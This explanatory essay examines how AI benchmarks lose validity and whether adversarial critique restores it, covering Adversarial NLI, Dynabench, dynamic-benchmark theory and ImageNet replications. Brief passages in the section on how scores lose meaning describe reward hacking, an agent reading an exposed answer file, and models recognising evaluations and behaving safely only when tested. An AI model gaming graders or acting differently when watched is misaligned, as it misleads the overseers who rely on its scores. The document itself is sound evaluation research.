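# Does adversarial critique keep AI benchmarks valid over time?

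## What AI benchmarks measure and how they stop measuring it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Benchmarks cover arithmetic, programming, medical knowledge, social bias and much else. Researchers use the scores to decide which methods to pursue, and companies report them when they announce new models. Regulators have begun to use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

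A higher score doesn't always mean a more capable or safer system, though all of this assumes it does. A loose community of critics works to show where the assumption fails. They write harder questions, recheck answer keys, rerun old tests on new material and try to cheat the scoring. Such adversarial critique, a deliberate search for ways a benchmark gives wrong or misleading scores, might keep benchmarks valid over time, or it might only document their decay. Telling which requires a close look at what a score is.

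### From one task to a published score

A hypothetical benchmark contains 500 school arithmetic problems. One of them reads, "A bakery bakes 144 rolls, packs them in boxes of 12 and sells 9 boxes. How many rolls remain?" The answer on file is 36. A program called the harness sends each question to the model, sometimes with access to a calculator, and collects the reply. A grader then decides whether the reply is correct. Here the grader is a short program that compares the last number in the reply with the answer on file, but other benchmarks may use software tests, a second language model or a person. The model gets 430 problems right, and its developer publishes a score of 86%. Usually there is also a public leaderboard, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts as one of a benchmark's four parts, along with the problem, the dataset and the metric.

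The 86% depends partly on how answers are graded. This grader fails a model that replies "three dozen" or "36 rolls, which is 3 boxes". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of the rankings with those of HELM, an older large-scale evaluation. On four shared benchmarks that take free-form answers and require an exact match, the two sets of results hardly agreed (a mean correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), probably because HELM showed the models worked examples first and the newer study did not. On the other ten shared benchmarks, the mean correlation was 0.74. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but the harness clearly can change a ranking.

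Then somebody reads "86%" and concludes that the model is good at mathematical reasoning. That is the longest step of all.

### Validity, reliability and difficulty

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe intelligence or personality directly and have to infer it from answers.

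Validity is easy to confuse with reliability, which is the tendency of a test to give the same result when someone repeats it. If the model scores 86% on Monday and 86% on Thursday, the arithmetic test is reliable, and it may still be a reliable test of reading comprehension. (Reliability has its own limits. With 500 problems, chance in the choice of problems alone puts a margin of about three percentage points on either side of 86%, so a rival's 88% means little.)

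Difficulty is a third, separate matter. Requiring the answer to the bakery problem in Roman numerals inside a particular file format would lower scores without revealing anything more about a model's arithmetic. Real benchmarks do a milder version of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 21.1% of the benchmarks it reviewed require structured output formats, which can cause a model to fail a question even when it knows the answer.

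Desai and colleagues checked the validity of benchmarks with a method from the social sciences. Two benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should agree more with each other than with the ranking from a test of something else. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, does badly by this standard. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model might say John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by a difference of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Recent commercial model releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias figure.

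Two benchmarks correlated more strongly if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a subject. In a regression of these correlations, shared format had a weight of 0.275 and shared subject 0.138.

The BBQ result may partly reflect general ability, which Desai and colleagues did not subtract. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so a great many tests will correlate with reasoning. "Bias" is also a loose enough concept that two sound tests of it could disagree. Still, not every benchmark fails this kind of comparison. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, tracked its intended concept much more closely than it tracked reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The BBQ finding seems to be a good reason to be cautious about BBQ scores, but weaker evidence against bias testing in general.

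Benchmark authors seldom run checks of this kind. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then recorded how each one defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and argued for its conclusions. Their main counts:

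| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned concepts on which experts disagree, such as harmlessness. Nearly every article had a weakness somewhere.

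These figures count only what authors wrote in their papers. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper never argues that it is, and including an argument doesn't make a benchmark valid. The coding was also somewhat inconsistent. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is complete agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some of the most influential. It does show that about half the field publishes benchmarks without explaining why they should be trusted.

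### Five ways a score loses meaning

A benchmark can be valid on the day of its release and stop being so later, although nobody has changed a word of it.

The most familiar way a benchmark stops measuring is saturation, when the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. If four models solve 497, 498, 498 and 499 of the 500 arithmetic problems, their order is luck. How common saturation is depends on how it is defined. Desai and colleagues called a benchmark saturated if the gap between the top model and the median model was below 0.05 on a normalised scale, and only four of their 56 benchmarks qualified. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of sixty language-model benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues, which finds that saturation is now the norm. Both results can be right, because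 the 53 models in the Desai study included some very small ones. These pull the median down, so the gap can exceed 0.05 even when the leading systems are tied at the top.

Contamination is the exposure of a model to a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. The model can then recall an answer such as "36" without doing the subtraction. This can happen unintentionally because models train on text from the web, where public tests are posted. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 filled in masked answers from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, in 57% of cases, well above chance. Wohnig and colleagues have a stake in the issue because they are promoting a platform of secret tests, but they did not conduct the audit.

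A broken task is one whose description, answer or grader is faulty enough to make its result misleading. If the answer key for the bakery problem wrongly says 26, a model that has memorised the key gets the point and one that calculates correctly doesn't. A few such errors hardly matter while the best systems score 40%, but they matter a lot as scores approach 100%. If one task in twenty has a wrong answer in the key, a model that calculates every answer correctly scores 95%, so a score of 99% is evidence that a model got some answers another way, such as by memorising the key.

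Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It mainly concerns agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files. For example, if the harness leaves the answer file in a folder the agent can read, the agent can open the file and print the answers.

The fifth way applies only to capable models, which may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that they are being evaluated, and that this awareness affects their behaviour. This hardly matters for the bakery problem, since knowing that it is a test question does not help with the subtraction. For a safety test, it could matter more than the other four ways together.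 A model that declines to do harm only when it suspects a test would score very well, but its score would not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

### How a whole field comes to depend on one test

These faults would do limited damage if every research group used its own tests. Mostly they don't, and the reason is a good one.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a small budget for speech recognition and proposed a contest to see what the money achieved. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), research groups would compete for the highest accuracy on recordings they had not seen, the winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. In the first round, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University.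 A year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed it as "dumb engineering", and the shared test settled within two years a dispute that argument had not.

A common standard makes results from different groups comparable. This is also the first step towards convergence, in which a field adopts one benchmark as its common standard, because a test becomes more useful with every group that reports a score on it. Koch and Peterson found that a record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning venues. Sales add to the pressure to score well. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a well-known benchmark.

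Developers then train toward the test, which they can do without cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that if everyone keeps only the techniques that raise a particular score, those techniques will suit that test especially well, which amounts to contamination even if no answers leaked.

Last, researchers in a field neglect what its test doesn't measure. The speech contests scored systems on how many words they got right, regardless of which words carried the meaning. Machine-learning papers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots, removing that incentive. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, is a later case of convergence.

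Two old maxims describe how measures stop working. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, is usually stated as, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the process it should monitor. Campbell had school achievement tests in mind, among other things. In 1959, he and Donald Fiske also invented one of the better tools for acting on this warning, a validity check that Desai and colleagues adapted for AI. Neither law can be used to predict how fast a measure decays or whether anyone can repair it.

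*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) contains the best count of how far researchers have converged on the same datasets. Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and datasets, to study 133 research areas, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis. For each area they computed a Gini coefficient, the statistic economists use for income inequality. This is the average difference in use between all pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. It is 0 if papers are spread evenly over the datasets and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across areas was 0.60. With the small-sample correction that Koch and colleagues apply, an area whose four datasets are used 60, 25, 10 and 5 times has a coefficient of 0.60. Allowing for the size and age of each area, they estimated that the coefficient rose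 by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

The study provides less evidence about today's language models than its frequent citation might suggest. Concentration rose less in language processing than elsewhere, and whether it rose or fell there depended on the statistical model. The data also end before the first chatbots of the current kind. Koch and colleagues also think some concentration is healthy, because a field has to use a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good. The "epistemic monoculture" in the title of Koch and Peterson's paper refers to dependence on a single approach to AI, building ever larger neural networks, rather than on a single test. In their account, benchmarking encouraged this approach and cheap computing power made it possible.

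Machine learning researchers tuned their models against the same public tests for decades, although statistical theory calls for keeping test data locked away. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says of the outcome, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." This record is evidence against the view that Goodhart's law settles whether benchmarks can stay valid.

### What the critics attack

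Some critics test the model by writing questions that the best current system gets wrong, which gives a saturated benchmark room to measure improvement again. Auditors check task descriptions and answers one by one, following a stated method. Others test the grader by looking for ways to score points without doing the work. A last group tests the conclusion by building a new version of the benchmark, or running the old one under another harness, to see whether the scores and rankings hold.

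Each of these methods can succeed completely and still leave the other faults in place, so the choice between them matters. An auditor could approve every question in BBQ, because the wording is clear and the answers are right, but the accuracy score would still tend to reflect reasoning ability. Harder questions don't fix a leaky grader. A fresh copy of a safety test exposes memorised answers, but a model that can detect when it is being tested will probably detect the copy too. Statistical tools such as item response models, which estimate the ability of systems and the difficulty of questions together, can direct critics to suspicious parts of a benchmark but don't show what is wrong with them.

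The volume of criticism also doesn't show that benchmarks are getting better. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, and almost 55% dated from 2023 or later. They searched by following citations outward from one well-known critique, a method better suited to finding critics than to finding benchmarks that somebody fixed.

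For each case, the question is whether the test measured its intended ability better after the critics had finished, and for how long. Lower scores don't show that it did, because scores also fall when questions become obscure or grading becomes pedantic. Stronger evidence is that the broken tasks are gone and the ranking of systems holds on questions no model has seen. The improvement lasts from the repair until the leading systems tie again or somebody finds another fault.

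## Questions written to defeat the current model: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Computers took about 15 years to nearly match people on MNIST, an early benchmark of handwritten digits, and about seven to surpass them on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tests from 2018, saturated within a year. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing fixed tests with one collected in rounds. In each round, people would write questions that the best current model got wrong, and researchers would use those questions to help train a stronger model for people to attack next. Others had already run small contests between "builders" of language models and "breakers" who wrote examples to make them fail. Nie and colleagues used the idea to make a large benchmark for the whole field. They wrote that if it saturated, someone could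 always collect another round.

### How one round works

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a short passage and a statement about it, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The three answers are equally common in the Adversarial NLI test sets, so guessing scores 33%.

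A worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs, receives a passage and a target answer and writes a hypothesis that fits that answer. The model responds immediately, and the worker sees the probability it assigns to each option. The worker has up to five tries in the first round, and ten in later rounds, to write a hypothesis the model gets wrong. When the model gets one wrong, two other workers check whether the target answer is correct, and a third breaks a tie. Examples that fail this check are discarded.

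One passage distinguishes melee weapons, which are used in hand-to-hand combat, from ranged weapons, which act at a distance. A worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled this an entailment, but the correct label is contradiction. Two of the three people who checked the example chose contradiction and one chose neutral, which was enough agreement to include it.

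The test set contains only verified model errors, but the training set also includes attempts that the model got right. Models of that generation needed thousands of labelled examples before they could be tested on a task like this, so each round produced both a harder test and the training data for a stronger model, which became the target of the next round.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

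The first target was BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. For the second and third rounds Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model. They trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round also moved beyond Wikipedia to news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to articles. The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples.

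| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
| Examples the model seemed to get wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors that passed the human check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Score of RoBERTa after training on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Score of RoBERTa trained and tested without the passage | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

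The new test left models plenty of room to improve. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI, an older NLI benchmark, but less than half that on round three, even after training on all three rounds. The average time needed to produce a verified model error also rose, from a little over three minutes in round one to almost six in round two.

Many of the model's apparent errors were actually the writers' mistakes. Human checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round one, but only about 49% in rounds two and three. As a model improves, it makes fewer genuine errors, but writers keep making mistakes, so each round depends more on the checking than the last. The checking seems to have worked fairly well here, since an expert who reviewed 500 examples from each round judged only 3 or 4% ambiguous or debatable.

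The last row of the table is more worrying. A model that sees only the hypothesis has nothing to infer from, but it can still beat guessing by picking up habits of phrasing, such as the use of "not" in contradictions. On rounds two and three, reading the passage raised RoBERTa's score by only 2.6 and 1.6 percentage points. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that the questions were difficult. They ruled out poor training data by showing that RoBERTa, trained on their examples alone, reached about 86% on MNLI, another standard NLI test. Their explanation seems right, but it also means that the scores on those two rounds contained very little information about how well RoBERTa could read.

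### Dynabench opens the method to everyone

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public website. Anyone could type an example and see, almost immediately, the model's answer and which words had influenced it most. The site opened with four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. The NLI section kept the three existing rounds and began a fourth, with two different kinds of model as joint targets.

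Validated model errors made up 33.2% of the NLI examples and 43.9% of the hate speech examples, with the other two tasks in between. Kiela and colleagues saw this as proof that language processing was "far from solved". The rates mean little by themselves, because the writers were looking for failures and the interfaces and target models differed between tasks. The NLI rate is also much higher than the 8 to 18% in the table above, although nearly all the examples are the same. Presumably the two papers counted different things as an example.

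The hate speech project provides better evidence. Its organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers, and retrained the model after each of four rounds. For about half of the later entries, the analysts also wrote a second version, changed just enough to reverse the correct answer. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models tested in the HateCheck paper. Showing real improvement requires a result like this, on questions from outside the loop.

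An example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with roughly $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Costs should also rise with each round because more attempts to fool the model fail. Kiela and colleagues thought such benchmarks might still be good value if they lasted longer. There was some reason to hope they would, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had done barely better than guessing on Adversarial NLI when it had only a few examples to learn from.

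### Harder without being more valid

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agreed with the Dynabench team that the existing benchmarks no longer worked, but disagreed about how to fix them. They argued that collecting examples that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark, and that it can reward models for being different from the model the examples were written to defeat, even if they are no better.

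Suppose 1,000 questions represent some skill fairly, and models A and B each answer 800 of them correctly. Of the 200 questions each gets wrong, only 50 are the same. The builders of an adversarial benchmark choose A as their target and keep only the 200 questions it gets wrong. A scores 0% on this test and B scores 75%. If the builders had targeted B instead, A would have scored 75%. A developer could exploit this by training a model on different data from the target's, so that the two models make different mistakes.

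Something close to this happened in Adversarial NLI. With the same ordinary training, RoBERTa beat BERT on MNLI by 90.8% to 86.7%. On round one, which workers wrote to fool BERT, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT 0%. On rounds two and three, which targeted RoBERTa, BERT scored slightly higher (28.9% to 25.4%, then 28.8% to 22.1%).

Bowman and Dahl proposed four criteria for a good benchmark:

1. A higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the skill in question. A clear gain should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same skill on the same kind of text.
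2. The answers should be correct and unambiguous, or the scoring should allow for real disagreement. Whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich" depends on whom one asks.
3. The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect differences that matter. A few thousand questions can usually distinguish 80% from 81%. Distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.
4. The test should reveal harmful social biases and shouldn't reward systems for having them.

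Adversarial selection helps with the third criterion, because a harder test can be smaller if its answers are reliable. It does nothing for the fourth. It may damage the first, because it removes whatever the target model already does well. If the target model handles negation correctly, negation disappears from the test, and a later model that handles it badly loses no points. The content of Adversarial NLI did shift this way. Reasoning about numbers and dates appeared in 38% of the round-one examples the expert examined, and in far fewer by round three.

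They proposed instead to make better ordinary tests, with experts filling the gaps in what crowd workers write and several people checking each answer. They estimated that a set of 500,000 NLI examples with ten judgements each would cost over $1 million. They did see a place for adversarial contests in which people attack several systems and compare how difficult each one is to fool, so that no model is at a disadvantage from being the only target.

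The Dynabench paper, published the same month, answers several of these points, though it doesn't address Bowman and Dahl directly. To keep testing old skills, Kiela and colleagues recommended scoring models on every round so far, together with any good fixed test, and perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. Targeting several kinds of model at once would make the questions less specific to one of them, though they conceded that nobody can target models that don't exist yet. They also noted that machine translation researchers already managed to compare scores despite getting a new test set every year.

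The underlying disagreement is about what a benchmark is for. Kiela and colleagues considered worst-case performance much more interesting than average performance, because a system in a critical role will eventually meet difficult inputs. Bowman and Dahl wanted to measure a skill across its whole range. A collection of failures suits worst-case testing quite well, but it becomes misleading when someone puts the scores on a leaderboard and concludes that the top model understands language best.

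### How much the choice of target matters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the problem by automating the selection. Bowman was a co-author, so this wasn't an independent test of his argument, but the experiment was large, covering four existing language benchmarks and 18 models. For each model, the researchers trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples, deleted the test questions that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated this until few more dropped out. This produced a version of each benchmark aimed at that model. They then ran all 18 models on every version.

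Filtering against a stronger target model made the tests harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest target. The ranking of the models also changed from one version to another, and it changed a lot when strong targets were used on the two NLI benchmarks. Models that shared a base with the target did especially poorly. Some of the change in ranking is probably chance, because when every model scores between 35 and 45% on a three-way choice, a few answers can move a model several places.

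The filter also kept a disproportionate number of the examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended on the most disputed questions. It had no equivalent of Nie and colleagues' second and third readers. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same unfairness to the target model in Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, the two datasets that people had written against a model, but two datasets are too few to show how general this is. They didn't conclude that adversarial tests are useless. On this evidence, though, such tests are much more reliable for showing that there is room for improvement than for showing which model is ahead.

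### A randomised trial of adversarial writing

Supporters also hoped that adversarial questions would make better training material. If these questions capture a skill more fully than ordinary ones do, models that learn from them should do better elsewhere. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, a randomised study of 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. The result was unfavourable, and it is more credible because Kaushik and Kiela had both worked on Dynabench.

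The researchers randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three groups drew on the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, and writers earned a base rate of $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage. Writers in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for every question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay if all five did. The work took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions. The researchers then trained three kinds of model on samples from each group that had the same passages and the same number of questions per passage.

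RoBERTa scored 6.2 to 9.3 percentage points higher on earlier adversarial tests after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On twelve question-answering datasets from other sources, the adversarially trained models typically did worse. Mixing the new questions with the original training data didn't change this pattern.

A comparison by Kaushik and colleagues helps explain why. On questions from the original dataset, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 51.0% of the time after training on ordinary questions, and 41.4% after training on questions that had fooled BERT. After training on a random sample of all the questions the same adversarial group had written, whether or not they fooled BERT, the figure was 50.6%. The other two models showed a similar but less clear pattern. At least on this dataset, asking people to attack the model did little harm,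 and most of the damage came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT.

This finding is about training, and a poor training set could still make a good test. But it agrees with Bowman and Dahl's earlier argument that choosing test questions because a model fails them distorts the measurement of the skill.

Supporters could still object that one round isn't a fair trial of a method meant to run for years. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment with up to 20 small rounds on a limited set of passages. Writers worked without a model, against a fixed model, or against one that improved over the rounds. Phang and colleagues cite the result as evidence that many successive rounds produce better models, while a 2022 theoretical paper lists it among studies in which adversarial collection did not necessarily help. The two readings may be compatible,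 because the test hypotheses were about the same passages as the training data, and a gain there might not extend to other texts.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

The theoretical paper, *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022), asks whether the loop would keep producing better models under nearly ideal conditions. Its criterion is the quality of the models that people build with the benchmark, not the validity of the benchmark's scores.

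In their model, developers build a system in each round whose error rate on the current benchmark is at most ε, such as 1%. Annotators then find all the cases that this system gets wrong. The next benchmark mixes the starting data and every collection of errors so far in equal parts. At the end, a majority vote of all the systems decides each case. The aim is to minimize the vote's error rate.

If developers could always reach zero errors on the current benchmark, three rounds would be enough. No system would repeat an earlier system's mistake, so at most one of the three would be wrong on any case, and their majority vote would always be right.

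With a small error allowed, three rounds still help a great deal. The first system fails on at most ε of all cases. Its errors make up half of the second benchmark, so the second system can fail on at most 2ε of them, and the two systems share at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third systems and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote goes wrong only if at least two systems fail together, which happens in at most 11ε² of cases. If ε is 1%, that is 0.11%. (This assumes that the starting data represent the real cases well.)

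After that, progress can stop. Suppose ε is 10% and there are 800 equally important questions. The first system fails on 20 of them, including one that depends on a double negative. The second system corrects the other 19 but fails on 19 new ones and still gets the double negative wrong. Its benchmark gives half the weight to the original 800 questions and half to the 20 collected errors. It fails on 2.5% of the original questions and on one of the collected errors, or 5%, so its overall error rate is 3.75%, within the allowed 10%. The third system also fails on the double negative and on 19 new questions. When the three systems vote, every question except the double negative has at least two correct answers, so the vote is wrong on one question in 800.

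The fourth through twentieth systems can do the same. The double negative appears in every collection of errors, but always as one question among 20, so it never carries more than 5% of the weight and no developer has to fix it. Once there are 20 systems, developers can reuse old ones and stay within the limit. After 300 rounds the vote is still wrong on that question. In general, the error rate in this construction stays at ε²/8, which is 0.125% here.

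The Dynabench paper had predicted that, with earlier rounds kept in play, "any model biases will be fixed in the limit". In the example, one error survives even though every earlier round is kept. But this is a worst case. Shirali and colleagues proved that such a sequence can occur, and other sequences may do much better. An organiser who noticed the recurring question and gave it extra weight would also avoid this outcome, since the theory sets weights only for whole collections. Shirali and colleagues also considered weighting individual cases by how badly the combined system does on them. In theory, the system then keeps improving, but the method requires a calculation over every possible case.

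They simulated the loop 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 50 times on part of SNLI to see whether stalls occur without being contrived. They used only examples that a model of the same design had already learned, so a perfect score was possible. The average error of the vote still levelled off above zero in both cases. Runs tended to finish worse when their early systems shared errors as in the constructed example (correlations of 0.46 and 0.68). The models were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 adjustable parameters, so the simulations make the stall plausible but don't establish that it happens to large models.

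### Wrong answers and a costlier design

Label noise worsens the problem. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have randomly assigned answers in the key, and that the model gets 99% of the other 950 right. It will fail on about 10 sound questions and about 25 noisy ones, so noisy questions rise from 5% of the original set to 71% of the collected errors. If the next benchmark weights the original set and the collected errors equally, 38% of it will be noisy. Shirali and colleagues proved that a substantial share of the benchmark stays noisy over many rounds if the noise is large compared with ε.

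Real projects have people who check the answers, a defence that this calculation leaves out. In Adversarial NLI, they rejected about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds. Checkers can catch careless answers fairly easily, but they can do little except discard a question on which reasonable people disagree. The theory therefore supports spending more on checking as models improve, even if that means fewer new questions.

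Shirali and colleagues also found a design that overcomes the three-round limit. Organisers run three rounds and combine the resulting systems by vote. They add the errors of that vote to the starting data and run three more rounds, then repeat this with the errors of both votes. Finally, the three combined systems vote. The error is guaranteed to be at most 543ε³, which for ε = 1% is 0.054%, about half the 0.11% guaranteed after three rounds. The design needs nine rounds of data collection, which few organisers would pay for, and the rounds must happen in order because separate teams working in parallel might find the same weaknesses. For ε above about 2%, the guarantee is worse than the one for three rounds.

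Dynabench kept growing for a while. In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) added a service that runs submitted models in the cloud, where the organisers can measure speed and memory use as well as accuracy. Stored models can also be run on new tests, which makes scores easier to compare across rounds. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a software library for setting up new tasks on the platform. Parts of the method survive in newer projects. BenchJack, a program that attacks graders, uses a similar loop of attack and repair. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, uses the selection step. Its organisers tried submissions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Bowman and Dahl's objection and the arithmetic of label noise apply to that exam too.

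## New copies of old tests: ImageNet and GSM8K

A critic can write new questions using the same method as the old test, rather than trying to defeat a model, and see whether models do as well on them. Suppose a model scored 86% on the 500 bakery-style problems and scores 80% on 500 new ones. The model may be overfitted to the old test, meaning it does better on those 500 problems than on others of the same kind. Overfitting can come from contamination, or from developers trying many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best. But the new problems could also be slightly harder, which would cause the same six-point drop in a model that had never seen the old ones.

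Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap into parts. In terms of accuracy, their sum is:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

A is the model's accuracy on all the questions the old recipe could produce, and B is the same for the new recipe. The difference between the old score and A reflects overfitting, A − B reflects difficulty, and B minus the new score is chance. A large enough test keeps chance small, but nobody can observe A or B, so it's impossible to separate overfitting from difficulty using one model's scores. Comparing many models can help, because harder questions should lower the scores of similarly able models by about the same amount, while overfitting should cause the largest drops in the models that developers tuned most heavily.

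### Ten years of tuning on the same photographs

By 2019 researchers had competed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on the test images. If this had caused overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on new photographs.

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the original dataset, and two of them labelled the images under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals. They mixed these with some of the old test images for comparison and showed them in grids of 48 to workers on Mechanical Turk, who picked the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture. Recht and colleagues then chose 10,000 new images that workers had picked about as often as the old ones.

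Scores fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. (A forerunner on CIFAR-10 alone, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, gave a range of 4 to 10.) The ranking of the models hardly changed:

| Test and model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
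| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, top model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Models that scored higher on the old tests also lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If overfitting had been growing, later gains on the old tests would have come with smaller and smaller gains on the new ones.

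Scores depended heavily on how the researchers picked photographs. They built two more ImageNet tests from the same pool, using pictures that more of the workers had selected. All three sets had correct labels. Models scored 11.8 points below their old results on the set where workers had selected the average picture 73% of the time, 3.2 points below at 85%, and 2.1 points above at 93%. That 14-point difference is about as large as the range of scores among the neural networks that came after AlexNet.

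Recht and colleagues also gave a simple model of how a harder test can lower every classifier's score without changing the ranking. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. Its expected score is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If σ = 0, all the images in a test are equally hard. Then classifiers with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 84% and 69% on a test with μ = 0, and 73% and 54% on a harder test with μ = 0.4. The better classifier stays ahead and loses fewer points, even though neither is overfitted.

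This makes difficulty a good explanation for the drops, but it also weakens the case against overfitting a little. If a harder test alone produces smaller drops for better models, some overfitting among the newest models could go unnoticed. Recht and colleagues also conceded that tuning might account for a drop of about the same size in every model. Ruling this out would take a second test set split off from the original data and kept hidden for years, and they knew of none.

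It is still unclear why so much tuning did so little visible harm. Recht and colleagues suggested that researchers act on little besides new record scores, which limits how much they learn about the test images. Alternatively, the networks may have been too similar for anyone to pick one that happened to suit the test.

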